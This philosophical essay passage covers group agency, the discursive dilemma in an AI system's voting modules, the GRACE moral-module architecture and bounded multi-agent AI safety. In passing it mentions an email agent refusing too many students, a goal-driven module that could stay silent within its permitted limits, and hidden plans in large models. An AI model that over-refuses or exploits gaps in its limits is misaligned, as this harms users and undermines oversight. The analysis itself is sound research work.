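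The same article criticises the philosophers Philip Pettit and Christian List for assuming that each human being remains a single natural person, even though they accept that groups can be agents. A pharmacist on a hospital committee may conclude on its behalf that a drug costs too much, while privately thinking that the hospital should buy it. On Rovane's account, if the committee is a real agent, the first thought belongs to the committee's point of view and the second to the pharmacist's. She isn't being inconsistent, because part of the thinking in her head is no longer her own.

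Rovane sets aside the contested case of "rational automata", so applying her test to software goes beyond what she claims, but the result is sensible. One language model may work for two companies, with separate records and instructions for each. If it orders steel for one company and cancels a steel order for the other, it has nothing to reconcile, even though the same network made both decisions. If it does both for the same company on the same day, it probably has a conflict to reconcile.

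### Three modules and a dose

A group can lack rational unity even if all its members are rational. Suppose a hospital robot has three modules that vote on whether to give a patient a drug. All three accept that the robot should give the drug if and only if the order is genuine and the patient consents.

| | The order is genuine | The patient consents | Give the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
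| Module B | Yes | No | No |
| Module C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each module is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The robot withholds the drug and can't give a reason if a nurse asks why. Rational subagents can therefore make up an agent that isn't rational, just as an agent can benefit without its subagents benefiting.

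List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already found a version in courts, where three judges may have to decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it and therefore whether the defendant is liable. Two of those scholars, Kornhauser and Sager (2004), point out that by voting, such a group can rationally order its views about the reasons or its views about the outcomes, but not both. Mongin (2012) insists that the two problems are separate. The courts' problem is that two reasonable voting procedures can give different verdicts, whereas List and Pettit's is that a group that votes on every question can contradict itself.

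List and Pettit prove that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider every procedure that turns the members' judgements into judgements for the group. They want the group's judgements to be complete, so that it accepts either each proposition or its negation, as well as consistent and closed under logic, so that it accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts. No procedure guarantees this while meeting three conditions:

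- **Universal domain.** The procedure works for every possible combination of rational individual judgements.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which members hold which judgements.
- **Systematicity.** Two propositions with the same pattern of support get the same result, whatever they are about.

The drug example proves this for three members. Let *P* be "the order is genuine" and *Q* be "the patient consents". Two modules accept *P*, two accept *Q*, and two accept ¬(*P* ∧ *Q*), the claim that *P* and *Q* are not both true. Anonymity and systematicity require the procedure to treat propositions with equally many supporters alike, so the robot must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept ¬*P*, ¬*Q* and *P* ∧ *Q*, which is also a contradiction.

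The argument extends to any larger odd number of members. We can add members in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, and each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions. With an even number, half the members may accept *P* and half ¬*P*, and then the procedure has to treat *P* and ¬*P* alike.

Someone might object that a group can't be irrational because it isn't an agent. Levi (1982) discusses a similar complaint by the economist James Buchanan, who objected to judging voting as though society had preferences of its own. Levi considers the reply that groups are sometimes agents, since they make choices to promote ends. Whether or not societies are agents, the robot must either give the drug or withhold it, and people who rely on it need to know the grounds for its choice.

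### Giving up a condition

List and Pettit describe how real groups get around the theorem. Members may talk until their views converge. Their views need only converge enough that the members can line up from left to right so that, on every proposition, everyone who accepts it stands on one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of members, majority voting then gives the views of the member in the middle, which are consistent. A group can also appoint one member to decide, which violates anonymity, or leave some questions open, which violates completeness.

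The most useful option for a designer is to have members vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results. This violates systematicity and can produce a decision that no member supports. List and Pettit imagine workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to make this sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each of three workers rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each premise, so if they vote on the premises, they have to give up the pay rise.

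Voting on the premises also changes how often a system makes each kind of mistake. Suppose each of the robot's modules is right about each premise 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent. The table shows how often the robot would give the drug.

| True situation | Vote on the premises | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The order is genuine and the patient consents | 80.3% | 70.5% |
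| The order is genuine but the patient does not consent | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| The order is not genuine and the patient does not consent | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the premises gets the drug to more of the patients who should have it, but also to more of those who shouldn't. A designer who thinks mistakes about consent are especially bad could also require all three modules to agree on consent, while settling the order by majority. If the order was genuine but the patient hadn't consented, the robot would then give the drug only 0.7% of the time, but it would treat just 46% of the patients who should get it.

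This makes the theorem less of an obstacle for machines than for committees. Fairness may require people to treat all questions and all members alike, but it doesn't require a designer to give software modules equal votes. The designer still has to choose which judgements take priority, even if every module is rational.

The choice comes up again over time. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it must vote on whether to cut other spending, and its earlier decisions bear on the answer even if different majorities made them. A software agent that works on a project for weeks is in the same position when it adds new conclusions to a record of old ones.

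### Whether one mind does any better

Kornhauser and Sager contrast groups with an idealised individual "who had worked out all the kinks" and whose reasons and conclusions therefore agree. A real individual's reasons and conclusions may still conflict. *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (Kavka 1991) questions the common assumption that a single person's choices are easier to make sense of than a group's. Someone with several aims could face some of the same difficulties as a committee, although economists often suppose that a person's choices accurately reflect her values.

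Suppose a traveller compares three hotels by price, comfort and location:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Astoria | Bristol | Central |
| Comfort | Bristol | Central | Astoria |
| Location | Central | Astoria | Bristol |

The Astoria beats the Bristol on two criteria out of three, the Bristol beats the Central on two, and the Central beats the Astoria on two. If she prefers whichever hotel in each pair wins on more criteria, her preferences are circular. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a few plausible conditions. List and Pettit (2004), in a companion article with the same main title, compare Arrow's theorem with their own theorem about judgements.

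An individual can escape the circle more easily than a committee can. The traveller can ask how much cheaper the Astoria is and how much less comfortable, and decide that a small saving isn't worth a bad night. Comparing the sizes of the differences removes the circle, just as adding up the values reported by the subagents for price and comfort gave the travel assistant a single best seat. A committee's members may not agree on how one person's loss compares with another's gain. But the individual has this advantage only when her aims share a common scale, so it would not help the man who couldn't compare political freedom with material security.

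In a comment on Kavka, Moreh (1993) discusses whether a person can face an internal prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both do worse than if they had cooperated. A woman might sometimes be in the mood to work and sometimes in the mood for company. When she wants to work, she cancels plans with friends, and when she wants company, she skips work. Each mood gets more of what it wants by breaking the other's plans, but she ends up with a poor reputation at work and few friends. This would be a true prisoner's dilemma only if each mood made its choices separately. If she can make one decision for both, she is a single agent with a difficult trade-off to make.

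Language models may have a related difficulty. The models that often changed their verdicts on personal quarrels when they had to explain first were, in effect, sometimes reasoning to a verdict and sometimes finding reasons for one they had already given. A court that switched between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion would be inconsistent in much the same way. But nobody has shown that the models' verdicts changed because different parts of them disagreed.

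### Reasons in one module and goals in another

A designer can easily build a whole that responds to reasons better than any of its parts. Suppose a robot has three modules. One checks whether a drug order is genuine, another checks whether the patient consents, and the third unlocks the drug cabinet only if both answer "yes". The module that checks the order doesn't respond to a refusal, and the one that unlocks the cabinet receives only the other two modules' answers. Together, the modules withhold the drug when the patient refuses it. However, the robot responds only to the two facts its designer thought of, so it would give a drug to a consenting patient who was allergic to it.

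In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose a design that could take in new reasons. They object that most AI systems "flatten" the pursuit of goals and the limits on it into one rule for choosing actions. If the rule is a neural network, people can't see the grounds for a decision, challenge one part of it or test the moral limits separately.

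GRACE has a moral module, which determines what kinds of action are permissible, and a decision-making module, which chooses the most useful action within those limits. The decision-making module can contain almost any existing agent, such as a language model. A third component checks the decision-making module's choices before they take effect. Jahn and colleagues call GRACE a multi-agent system because each module has its own inputs, internal state and outputs.

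The moral module reasons about types of action, such as reporting a risk, while the decision-making module chooses particular acts, such as dialling a number. People have reasons to protect someone's privacy, but not to produce one sequence of words rather than another, so a system must work out which acts count as protecting privacy.

For the reasoning itself, Jahn and colleagues adapt a logic by the philosopher John Horty. It contains default rules, which apply unless something defeats them, and a ranking that determines which rule wins a conflict. They illustrate it with an imaginary AI therapist, which they say they are not recommending. It starts with two rules:

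- **Privacy.** D(*X*) → protect *X*. If *X* is sensitive information, protect it.
- **Wishes.** W(*X*) → follow *X*. If the patient expresses a wish *X*, follow it.

The rule about wishes has priority. A patient then writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. He has revealed where he will be, which is sensitive information, but has not expressed a wish. Only the privacy rule applies, so the moral module requires the system to protect his location. The system can't send anyone to help without revealing where he is, so it does nothing.

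A "moral advisor", who may be a human overseer or a committee, sees this and objects. The objection has a set form, consisting of what the system did, what it should have done, and the reason. Here, it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds a new rule:

- **Harm.** F(*X*) → report *X*. If harm *X* is sufficiently foreseeable, report it.

It ranks this rule above the privacy rule, because the privacy rule led to the mistake. Suppose the patient now sends the same message but asks the therapist not to intervene. All three rules apply. The harm rule outranks the privacy rule, but there is no ranking between the harm rule and the rule about the patient's wishes, so the moral module permits the system either to report the danger or to respect the request. The decision-making module must choose, perhaps by estimating how serious the danger is or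 whether help would arrive in time.

The example shows how a system can acquire a reason and how people can find out which reason it used. Wright and Sparks wanted machines to respond to normative reasons, and this is one way to begin. But the design gives the least guidance when reasons conflict, which is when the patient needs it most. The moral module does not determine which of two conflicting reasons is stronger, so the choice passes to the module that pursues goals. If that module's goal were to keep patients using the service, it could stay silent and remain within the limits.

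The advisor could fix this case by ranking harm above wishes. But a higher rule defeats a lower one even when the reason behind it is weak on that occasion, so the system might also have to report a patient who planned to run a marathon on an injured knee. The advisor would then need to add exceptions. It is also odd that, once harm has defeated privacy, the system is no longer required to protect the patient's location, even if it decides to respect his wish and report nothing. In that case nothing conflicts with his privacy, so the privacy rule should presumably apply again.

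Jahn and colleagues treat the system as if it were a moral agent without claiming that it is one. On Rovane's account, the system probably isn't a person. Its moral module can detect that two rules conflict, but it leaves the conflict unresolved unless an advisor intervenes, so the commitment to unity seems to belong to the people who maintain the rules.

There is little evidence yet about how well the design works. Two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, show that people can build versions of it. Jahn and colleagues are developing a full implementation. They plan to measure how much the design reduces an agent's usefulness, how reliably the agent follows the norms in new situations, and whether it can learn from real overseers and justify itself well to them.

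### Many small agents or one large model

GRACE puts limits around a powerful agent. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose making the agents themselves less powerful too. Each agent would have deliberately limited abilities, information, permissions or computing resources, but together they could do what no single agent can. For example, an office assistant shouldn't give the same agent access to private data, untrusted web pages and outside communication. If separate agents hold these powers and can pass only certain kinds of message to one another, people can inspect the messages.

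The main safety argument is that developers find it hard to remove a large model's harmful abilities without damaging its useful ones. A narrow agent has less room for hidden plans, and engineers can test it against a short description of what it may receive, do and return. They may also be able to trace a fault to one component and repair it without changing the rest. Hyland and colleagues also point out that people have long experience of governing firms, markets and other collections of limited agents, but much less of governing a single system with very broad abilities.

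These arguments are plausible, but they rest largely on analogy and on results from particular kinds of system. Hyland and colleagues say the field lacks a general theory of when many agents outperform one under the same limits on resources. They don't think many agents are always better, and they raise objections to their own proposal. Agents that are harmless separately may do harm together. The planning ability that makes an agent useful may also make it dangerous, so developers can't always remove the danger without losing the usefulness. And if a single coordinator sees everything and directs all the other agents, it becomes the large, powerful agent the design was meant to avoid.

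Dividing a system into parts also adds less protection if the parts make the same mistakes. Suppose three modules each miss 10% of the cases in which a patient has not consented. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only one case in a thousand. If half of each module's failures come from a flaw that all three share, such as a gap in their training data, all three will miss about 5% of cases, 50 times as many. Three copies of one language model with different instructions may be closer to the second situation.

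Limited information can also make the whole less responsive to reasons. The professor's email agent turned away too many students over a week, although it had a good reason for each refusal. If a separate agent handled each message and had no record of the others, none could notice the pattern. Hyland and colleagues recognise that a single agent may do better when a task requires considering all the information together, as many moral judgements do. A designer could add an agent that sees only the totals, but would first have to realise that the totals matter.

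### Where responsiveness and responsibility lie

Fischer and Ravizza divided the ability to respond to reasons into recognising them and acting on them. GRACE assigns these abilities to different modules. The moral module recognises that a patient's danger is a reason to report it but can't make the report. The decision-making module can make the report but may not recognise the reason. If it doesn't, only the whole system responds to reasons.

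An experiment could test whether a particular system works this way. Researchers could vary whether the patient was in danger, first with the moral module connected and then without it. If the underlying language model, without the module, still called for help when the patient was in danger and not otherwise, it was already responding to the reason. The module would have made the response easier to explain but would not have produced it.

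Much also depends on how the system recognises the facts its rules apply to. A patient who says he won't be needing next week's appointment may be in as much danger as one who announces a plan to harm himself, but the harm rule applies only if the system understands the hint. Logic can determine what follows from the danger only after something else has detected it. If a neural network does the detecting, the hardest part of responding to reasons happens in a component that people can't easily inspect, before the clear chain of rules begins.

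Responsibility need not lie with whatever responds to reasons. Suppose the hospital robot votes on the premises and gives the drug, but the patient had not consented, although the order was genuine. Modules A and C were wrong about consent, but C had voted to withhold the drug, as had B, which was right about everything. The robot gave the drug because of the voting rule, so the person who chose the rule has to answer for the decision. That person may have a good defence, since the rule gets treatment to more of the patients who should have it.

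Hyland and colleagues list liability for harm caused by interactions between agents as an unsolved problem. Systems of interacting agents may fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, because when separate teams build many small agents, each engineer may understand one agent thoroughly while nobody understands what the agents do together.

GRACE helps somewhat with this, because when the advisor objects to an action, the system's records show whether the moral module permitted the wrong thing or the system went outside what the module had permitted. The advisor also makes the final decision on the rules, so it is clear whom to hold responsible for them. But Jahn and colleagues allow the advisor to be a committee, and a committee can face the discursive dilemma too. Suppose three experts review a case in which the AI therapist stayed silent. One thinks it should have called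 for help because the danger was immediate. Another doubts that the danger was immediate, but thinks it should have called because the patient had agreed in advance to such calls. The third accepts neither reason and thinks silence was right. Most of the committee would tell the system that it should have called, but no single reason has majority support, and the moral module can't add a rule without a reason. If the experts vote on the reasons instead, they will have to approve the silence, although two of the three think it was wrong.
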